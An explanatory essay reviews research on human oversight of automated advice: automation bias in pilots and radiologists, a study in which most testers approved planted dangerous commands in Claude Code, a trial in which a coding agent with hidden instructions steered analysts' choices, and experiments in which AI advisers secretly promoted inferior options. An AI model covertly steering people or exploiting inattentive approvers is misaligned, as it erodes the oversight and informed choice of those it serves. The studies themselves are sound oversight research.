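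In a simulator study cited by Olson, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that showed an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. When the system automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer, pilots were less aware of how high they were, and so less likely to notice an order to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some pilots began to look for a fault in the autopilot.

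In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson reports that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control, as one would expect, but also if they had low trust in automation, so distrust alone did not make them good checkers. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about what it normally does.

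### Why rare errors get through

Experimenters have to plant many errors to measure how often people catch them. A good machine makes far fewer errors, which makes each one harder to catch. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises two explanations. One is that people who seldom find a target want stronger evidence before reporting one, which reduces both false alarms and correct reports. The other is that they give up sooner on each image.

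People can become much worse at spotting something when it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is due to haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and many of the misses disappeared. The searchers had answered "nothing there" out of habit and realised their mistake a moment later. But Wolfe's group later forced people to respond more slowly, and this did not help, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Many searchers never look at the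 target, so a chance to correct their answer would not help them. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists, cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, attributed more than a third of missed cancers to an incomplete search, in which the radiologist's eyes never rested on the area around the cancer.

Approving a recommendation is a different task from searching a picture, so these percentages do not apply to it, but the two explanations probably do. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has reason to read the next one less thoroughly and to want a stronger sign of trouble before refusing it.

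A more reliable agent can leave its user safer even if the user catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an agent makes ten bad proposals in every thousand and its user catches half of them, so five get through. A better version makes only one bad proposal in a thousand. The user now rarely sees one and catches only a tenth of them, so about 0.9 get through. But the approval step now stops only one error in every ten thousand proposals, compared with fifty before, and the user still has to answer every prompt.

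### Approving a coding agent's commands

The largest recent test comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show an approval prompt before it runs a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

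Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue may well explain the decline, but it cannot explain why about five in six testers approved the command even early on. The danger was not hard to recognise either, since an automated reviewer that Anthropic has introduced to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

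Users approve nearly every permission prompt in ordinary work too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of them; an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. However, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

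None of these percentages measures how often people catch a wrong recommendation. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful user should approve 97% of them. A user may also reject a plan either because it contains an error or because they would rather do the job another way.

In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all approval prompts. In the experiment, testers refused about 5% of dangerous prompts late in their sessions. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different people in different settings. But if people refuse dangerous commands hardly more often than commands in general, the approval step does almost nothing to screen out the dangerous ones.

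The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, so developers with months of work at stake may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, unlike most developers at work.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone is careful now and then, which matters to a company deciding whom to put in charge of approvals. Anthropic does not say how many safe commands the testers refused, so some of the 143 may have been people who refuse a lot. It also does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, people who click quickly may have made up more of the group with 50 or more prompts, and some of the decline would reflect who they were rather than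 how long they had been working.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify replacing the prompts, so a low human score helped its case. That is a good reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the finding. With 1,053 testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction, and the biases above would have to be very large for the true rate to be reassuring.

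### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors know far more about their task than the students did, and they are used to being responsible for the outcome. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the 2023 experiment that made automation bias a prominent worry in medical AI. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

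In this experiment, 12 of the 40 recommendations were wrong, so people can miss wrong advice even when it is common. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists erred more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

Advice can also leave people worse off than having none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions (the review says it raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold, but probably means the odds). Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. So at least some of them knew enough to get the case right, but abandoned that knowledge or never used it once the AI had answered.

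*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested doctors in simulated consultations rather than on written cases. An AI system gave them suggestions while they were still gathering information and forming their own ideas. This trial also found a sign of overreliance. The timing of the suggestions may add to the risk. Unlike a doctor reading a written case, who has all the facts on the page, a doctor in a consultation knows only what they have asked about. If a wrong suggestion steers the consultation, the doctor may never ask the question that would have exposed the error.

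### What separates catches from misses

The experiments with countable errors give a rough range:

| Who was checking | What was wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid (Skitka) | 6 wrong instructions in 100 events | 35% |
| The same students | 6 events that the aid did not announce | 59% |
| Students without an aid | The same 6 events | 97% |
| Radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 12 wrong suggestions in 40 | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
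| Paid software testers (Anthropic) | 1 dangerous command per session | 14% |

The tasks are too different for a ranking, but in none of these tests did people reject even half of the wrong recommendations.

The two groups of students had the same gauges and the same map. Those without the aid caught almost everything because they had to read the instruments to know when to act. Showing people the evidence is therefore not enough. Anthropic's testers could also see the whole dangerous command. Whether people catch errors depends on whether their work makes them examine the evidence whatever the machine recommends, or the recommendation lets them skip that step.

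Whether people skip checking a recommendation depends partly on how much time and effort it takes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's operators stopped noticing failures only when they had other tasks, and Olson and Sarter's pilots did worse when they were short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users of medical AI also defer to it more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use human approval for the hardest decisions, because they are often the slowest to check.

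To catch an error, people also need an expectation that it contradicts. An experienced radiologist has some idea what the image shows before reading the suggestion. The 757 pilots knew what they had asked the computer to do, but often didn't know everything it would do in response, so they missed the additional actions. This may be why Claude Code's users reject plans so much more often than commands. A plan describes the work in terms they can compare with what they wanted, and it arrives once, before the work begins. A command is one part of a job they have already agreed to, and to judge it they would have to work out what it does to files they may not have thought about. The rejection rates can't confirm this explanation, because they include rejections that have nothing to do with errors. A direct test would plant a harmful step in a plan, as the 2026 study did with a command, and count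 how many people removed it.

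## Does a person still decide when the AI gives its view first?

In the experiments on catching errors, the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong, so they could count how many people accepted them. Many professional decisions have no clearly wrong answer. For example, an analyst can measure a farm's productivity by dividing the harvest by the land it grew on or by the money spent growing it. Both measures are sound, but they can lead to different conclusions. If an AI agent proposes one and the analyst agrees, the analyst may have left the decision to the agent, even though there was no error to catch.

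Such choices can decide the result of a study. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The paper attributes such disagreements to an accumulation of reasonable choices rather than to mistakes or lack of expertise.

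### Measuring deference with a coin flip

When no advice is wrong, how often people agree with the AI is weak evidence that its advice influenced them, because they might have preferred the same option anyway. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) solved this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by choosing at random which option the agent would favour.

Suppose a coin flip decides which of two measures the agent favours, and 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent said. Then 80% would agree with the agent when it favoured yield per hectare and 20% when it favoured the other measure, an average of 50%. The average would be the same whatever the analysts' own preferences, as long as the agent didn't influence them. Average agreement well above 50% is therefore due to the agent's influence.

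The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has. They spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand its advisory service for farms or close it. Its board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices the analysts faced:

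| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By how they changed after joining the service | By their levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | The cooperative's full membership |
| How to weight farms | All equally | By how much they produce |
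| What to recommend | Expand the service | Close it |

The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) that each of the first four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. They could therefore easily move it across the board's threshold. Analysts could also recommend a one-year trial as a compromise.

For every decision, the agent had hidden instructions to favour a particular side. It had to make the best honest case for that side, without distorting the data, and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants suspected that the agent's opinions were assigned.

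### What the analysts did

On the four analytical choices, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time. One interpretation is that the agent settled some decisions and the participants settled the rest independently, agreeing with the agent on half of those by chance. The agent would then have settled 72% of the decisions, because 72 plus half of the remaining 28 is 86.

The agent's effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and less certain. Its leaning moved recommendations by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which means that if the leaning had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial could not measure this effect precisely. By then, the analysts also had an estimate they could compare with the board's threshold, so there was less to argue about.

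But the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used the coin flips for the four earlier choices to predict whether participants would recommend expanding or closing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This needs repeating with new participants, but it fits how the task works, because someone who influences how an analyst calculates a number has less need to influence what the analyst says about it.

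KIberblick reports that when the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. The 60% probably comes from few cases, since the agent gave its view first in 77% of the decisions. If participants spoke first in the other 23%, they did so in fewer than 50 decisions, and the agent would have disagreed in about half of those.

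The trial cannot show how much the order mattered, because nobody randomised whether the analyst or the AI gave a view first. Analysts who stated a view early may have been surer of it. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, though this seems unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect.

Analysts with more experience, more education or less trust in AI were not reliably harder to sway, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report. But with 50 people, the trial could have detected only large differences between such groups.

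### Whose judgement the analysts thought it was

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

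If a client asks why an analyst measured yield per hectare, the analyst will naturally give a reason for measuring it, whoever first thought of it. The participants were therefore not necessarily hiding anything, and the 15% is weak evidence that they were unaware of the agent's influence. It more strongly supports the conclusion that a client cannot detect this influence by reading the analyst's explanation.

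People also misjudge what influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it, citing the property's features and their professional judgement.

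### Was this reasonable persuasion?

The analysts' behaviour has a fairly innocent explanation. The agent argued honestly, both options were sound, and they were new to farming. Someone with no opinion on how to measure a harvest loses little by accepting a good argument for one measure, and might well accept the same argument from a colleague. We also want experts to change their minds when they hear a good reason to.

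However, the analysts usually chose whichever option they had heard an argument for. To weigh the options they needed arguments for both, but the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. The analysts could have asked, but in 39% of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. That looks more like going along with the agent than being persuaded by it, although Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which it was.

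People can also follow AI advice when it favours a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues secretly instructed AI advisers to promote inferior options. The 233 participants rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after taking advice. The advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. The participants were consumers, not professionals working in their own field, but the result makes it harder to assume that people would resist an agent that recommended the weaker option.

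Even if every analyst acted reasonably, the cooperative's board would receive a competent report without learning that another sound method might have reversed the recommendation. A reviewer who looks only for errors would not tell the board this either, because the report contains none.

### When many experts use the same model

In the trial, coin flips assigned the agent's side, which spread its influence evenly over both sides. An ordinary AI model has its own preferences, which are the same for every user. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

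The effect on a whole profession could be large. Suppose analysts working without AI would split evenly on each of the four choices. About 6% of them would reach any particular combination. If they all used one model and followed it as often as the participants did, about 55% would reach the model's combination (0.86⁴). The 29 teams that studied referees disagreed, which showed that the answer depended on the method. Teams that share a model might agree and take their agreement as confirmation, which IT之家 calls a false consensus.

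This calculation is probably an overestimate, because an agent without hidden instructions may argue less firmly for its preferences. Human experts also share habits from their training. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026), a researcher at the University of Graz, compares this training to a system prompt, the standing instructions given to an AI model. She suspects that people are easier to sway on tasks that matter little to them, and considers the cooperative's problem fairly low-stakes and neutral. She still thinks that small influences on many people could add up to a powerful force.

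Changing the model or its instructions can change the conclusions too. Bertran and colleagues had AI analysts test three hypotheses on fixed datasets thousands of times, and used another AI system to remove invalid analyses. Among the analyses that remained, support for a hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between analysts told that it was implausible and analysts told to search hard for support. The instruction to search hard openly encouraged bad practice, so the gap is larger than ordinary use would produce.

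### Analysts who worked without the AI

Eleven more analysts did the cooperative's task without the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The analysts without the agent also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

These 11 people chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill, effort or familiarity with the tools, any of which could explain part of the gap. Coin flips decided which side the agent took, but not whether an analyst had an agent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the agent swayed decisions, but much weaker evidence that it improved the work.

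Still, six flawed analyses out of 11 against about three out of 50 is a big difference, and the agent's competent coding plausibly explains part of it. If so, the participants left many decisions to the agent, and their analyses were sounder as a result. Without it, they would decide more for themselves but might also make more coding errors.

### Deciding whether to answer at all

Before choosing an answer, a person has to decide whether they know enough to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this step, with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked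 details that it tended to make up.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. With AI, the figures were 6% and 3%. In the other three, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left the pay unchanged for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

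| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

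People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so some of them must have dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They were also far more confident. In the second experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

Paying people made them consult the AI less often when they had the choice, and made people with AI more accurate. It did little to bring back "I don't know" answers. Under this payment scheme, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the averages from the last experiment, people who saw the AI's answers would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and people without AI would lose about 4 cents.

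The participants did not know that the advice was usually wrong, so they may have been delegating sensibly, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the bad advice rules this out. Someone who has found AI usually right about facts has good reason to answer instead of declining, and would earn more by doing so if the model were reliable. The experiments show that an available answer nearly removes people's hesitation when the answer is bad, but nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. Participants also had only a few cents at stake on film trivia, so professionals with more to lose might hesitate more.

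### Expertise and delegation

These experiments recorded people's answers but not how they worked. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure.

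There are several defensible ways to create a stand-in for whether someone leaves, but the agent, left to itself, created it from the same data it then used for prediction. It might, for example, label people with few meetings as leavers and then find that few meetings predict leaving. The resulting model looks more than 90% accurate but gives no information about who will leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this flaw in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed.

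The eight participants with the most data-science expertise more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions. The 12 novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the result. On questions afterwards about how their own model worked, the experts averaged 51% and the novices 22%. But three of the experts scored zero. One of the three had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reading what they produced.

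How much people delegated was closely related to how well they understood the result. Those who stayed more involved understood more but finished less. Participants with high understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, and the rest completed 76%. Their work was also slightly more valid, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

Participants' descriptions of how they work did not reliably predict how much they delegated. Seven of the 12 novices had described themselves as more involved than they were during the task, and none as less involved. One designer described a human-led way of working but sent the agent only two prompts, one of which contained the entire brief. The designer's notebook had everything the task required, but the designer could not explain how the model worked. The novices had been describing their usual work, however, and may have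 delegated more than usual because the task was unfamiliar.

Only two participants recognised the circular reasoning or deliberately avoided it, and both were experienced data scientists. One could explain everything about the work but had completed only an eighth of it when the 30 minutes ran out. The company had originally used the task as a hiring test, without AI, and allowed several days for it.

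## What happens when the machine decides and a person carries it out?

The administrator who types in an AI agent's database command may be there to check it or only to carry it out, and often nobody has told them which. The administrator is free to refuse if the company wants a second opinion, but refusing may look like a failure to do the work if the company only needs somebody with access.

A person who carries out a machine's instructions affects the result even if they have no wish to interfere. Suppose an AI system running a chemistry experiment sends a technician an instruction to add 50 millilitres of acid to a flask within a minute. The technician may be busy and start three minutes late, or add 30 millilitres and stop because the mixture is bubbling. They may pick up the wrong bottle, or refuse because the step looks dangerous. They may also notice that the flask is already warm,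 which the system has no sensor to detect, and cool it first.

Some of a technician's departures from the plan ruin the experiment and others save it. Unless the technician reports them, the system will choose its next step as if the last one had been carried out as planned. By contrast, rejecting a proposal at an approval prompt leaves a record.

### Showing the situation or giving an order

Designers can give the person who must act two kinds of display. A status display describes the situation, such as ice forming on an aircraft's tail. A command display gives the action to take, such as raising the nose. Of the four stages of automation, a status display automates the analysis, and a command display also automates the decision.

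In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared status and command displays by having 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display, and nine had neither. Icing is a demanding test because ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to ice on the wings, and the pilot may have little time to work out where the ice is.

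Both status and command displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no display. Performance dropped most with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had eighteen people choose quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Sometimes the computer only laid out the relevant information, and sometimes it also ranked the options or recommended one. It was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. At 80% reliability, the computer's mistakes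 reduced people's accuracy more when it had ranked or recommended options than when it had only given information. At 60%, its mistakes reduced accuracy in both cases.

Both experiments were small, and nine pilots per display is too few to say how large the difference is, but it has a plausible explanation. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the aircraft isn't behaving as if it had ice there, whereas one who reads "raise the nose" can obey without thinking about ice. Deciding takes time, though, and some situations don't leave enough.

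### How two aircraft avoid each other

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. If one comes too close, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" so the crew can look for it. If there is still a risk of collision, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command such as "climb, climb". Under the standard procedure, the pilot switches off the autopilot, starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, and reaches a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

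When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their commands so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both crews obey, the aircraft move apart at 50 feet per second. If one crew ignores the command and stays level, the gap grows half as fast. If that crew does the opposite of its command, at the same rate as the other aircraft, it cancels the other crew's correct response and the gap does not grow.

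A collision advisory differs from most recommendations because either climbing or descending might be safe, depending on what the other crew is about to do. In the few seconds available, the command itself is the best evidence of that.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. They collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU)'s *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) records the sequence of events to the second.

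| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands a descent; the pilot obeys about two seconds later | The pilot starts to descend; TCAS commands a climb |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
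| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | |
| 8 | | TCAS commands a faster climb |

TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, and this kept their paths from crossing. The controller in Zurich, who could not see the TCAS commands, had also told the Tupolev to descend. He was working alone at two screens while technicians serviced the equipment, and the visual alarm that should have warned him of the conflict minutes earlier was not working. He missed the Boeing's radio report because another aircraft called at the same time.

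The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after TCAS issued the command to climb, the copilot pointed it out, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot briefly pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from steepening, but pushed forward again after the controller repeated his instruction.

According to the BFU, the controller's order came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS commands would normally have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

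TCAS can reverse its commands when a crew disobeys them by doing the opposite, but only under certain conditions. For example, the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two were descending at almost the same altitude, so they never met the conditions. The Boeing's crew then obeyed the command to descend faster, which brought their plane closer to the Tupolev.

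The rules at the time did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS, the controller or their own judgement. An international manual gave pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's own manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions. A crew trained on such documents could reasonably think that the controller's instructions took priority over TCAS. The BFU listed these contradictions among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich.

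The BFU also argued that obeying TCAS is the only workable rule. It wrote that the pilot should in principle have the final say, but "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The Tupolev's crew, for example, had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute, and one of them had reported it in sight. Yet the controller told them it was ahead to the right when it was to the left, and the navigator expected it to pass beneath them.

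Guidance is now much clearer. The airline association IATA tells pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to inform the controller at once. BAZL, the Swiss aviation office, applies the same rule in *Resolution advisories* (2025), which gives the example of an airliner that had to break off its approach and climb because a light aircraft was doing aerobatics below it.

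### How often pilots comply

Unlike accidents, radar data can show whether pilots usually follow the rule, because aircraft transmit their advisories to the ground. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) studied more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe and found one advisory for about every 6,500 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would therefore get one roughly every nine years. After eight seconds, pilots had followed only 38% of the advisories, and in 34% of cases they were moving in the opposite direction to the command.

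These figures made pilots look worse than they were. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then accelerates at the expected rate needs about three more seconds to get from level flight to 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who was climbing fast when they got a TCAS instruction to level off might still be climbing after eight seconds, and the researchers would have counted this as an opposite response.

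Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, therefore repeated the analysis with an allowance for reaction time and acceleration. Grouping their counts by type of command gives these results:

| Response after 8 seconds | All | Level off | Climb or descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 55% | 63% | 31% |
| Too weak | 31% | 28% | 39% |
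| None | 9% | 4% | 23% |
| Opposite | 1% | under 1% | 3% |
| Excessive | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Open defiance of TCAS, as at Überlingen, is rare. Crews more often comply only partly, with nearly a third of responses in the right direction but too weak. The results were more worrying when TCAS told a crew in level flight to climb or descend, as it did at Überlingen. In 24 of those 38 cases, the crew had made no noticeable change after eight seconds.

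Pilots themselves report fewer failures. *TCAS RA not followed*, a leaflet from Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, describes a survey in which 3,800 pilots reported not following 15% of advisories. This conflicts less with the radar data than it seems to, because the radar figure for failures falls from 45% to about 10% if weak or excessive responses count as following the command. Many pilots probably believe they obeyed when they did too little.

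The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. They may also have good reason to think an advisory unnecessary. Most level-off commands occur when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards altitudes 1,000 feet apart. Both crews intend to level off in time, but TCAS has no information about their plans and calculates the risk from their current speeds. A pilot who has received several such commands, or heard about them from colleagues, may respond less urgently to the next one.

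In close encounters where pilots received a single command to descend, Michalski and Drozdowski found that those who followed it passed the other aircraft with an average of 393 feet of vertical separation, compared with 250 feet for those who did not respond. But these averages come from only five and nine cases, respectively, and the encounters may have differed in other ways. In 84% of all encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so a pilot who ignored it could not disrupt coordination with a command to the other aircraft.

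Bainbridge's argument about such jobs implies that a machine could also fly the manoeuvre, and Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot. In the simulator study *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Automatic execution raised full compliance overall but did much worse on climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Automating the manoeuvre therefore removes the pilot's hesitation but does not guarantee that every manoeuvre goes as commanded.

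### Why doctors override drug alerts

Doctors reject automated advice far more often than pilots do. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that can be harmful together, hospital software usually displays an alert, and the doctor can either change the prescription or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of such alerts. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

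A figure like this would be alarming in aviation, but many overrides in medicine are correct. Harvard RMF, a patient-safety organisation, summarises an intensive care study in which about four in five overrides were appropriate. An earlier study by the same group, described in PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and found only seven cases of harm from a drug.

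One reason is that the alerts are often unhelpful. The publisher Pharmaceutical Press cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that set off an alert. The alerts probably prevented 402 cases of harm, or about one for every 700 of these prescriptions. Doctors might have prevented more harm by accepting more of the useful alerts, but most alerts concern prescriptions that would have done no harm.

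Doctors also know things about a patient that aren't taken into account by software that only compares a prescription with a list of dangerous drug pairs. The patient may have taken both drugs for years without trouble, or may be in intensive care, where nurses will notice a bad reaction quickly. The alternative drug may be worse for this patient.

Still, in the intensive care study, inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90% between studies. That range is too wide to reflect doctors' skill alone, and probably also reflects different alerts and different standards of what counts as appropriate. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients, so researchers know much more about how often doctors override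 alerts than about how overriding them affects patients.

### When to obey and when to use judgement

Pilots and doctors do better under opposite rules, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a share *w* of the machine's instructions are wrong. An operator who may refuse rejects a share *c* of the wrong instructions and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. Each wrong instruction rejected avoids a harm of size *A*, and each right instruction rejected causes a harm of size *B*. Letting the operator decide is better than requiring obedience if

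*w* × *c* × *A* > (1 − *w*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose a collision-avoidance system gives one wrong command in a hundred, and obeying a wrong command is as bad as refusing a right one. Even a pilot who spots every wrong command does more harm than good by refusing more than about 1% of the right ones. Now suppose 80% of drug alerts are unnecessary, and ignoring a necessary one is ten times as bad as changing a prescription for nothing. A doctor who recognises 90% of the unnecessary alerts can wrongly dismiss up to 36% of the necessary ones and still do better than a doctor who obeys every alert. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that whether overriding advice helps depends heavily on how good the advice is.

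A shortage of time makes *f* larger and *c* smaller, because a hurried operator can't tell right instructions from wrong ones. Deliberating is also dangerous when the aircraft are seconds apart, whereas a doctor writing a prescription usually has time to look at the patient's record first.

Private knowledge has the opposite effect if it is accurate. A doctor who knows the patient's history can reject a bad alert without becoming more likely to reject a good one. Seeing another aircraft at night is a less reliable source of such knowledge than it may feel, because its altitude is hard to judge and the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

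Überlingen shows that a refusal does more harm, so *B* is larger, when other people are acting on the assumption that the operator will obey. Similarly, in a warehouse where software routes several forklifts through the same aisle, a driver who takes a sensible shortcut may end up in the path of another driver who is relying on the plan.

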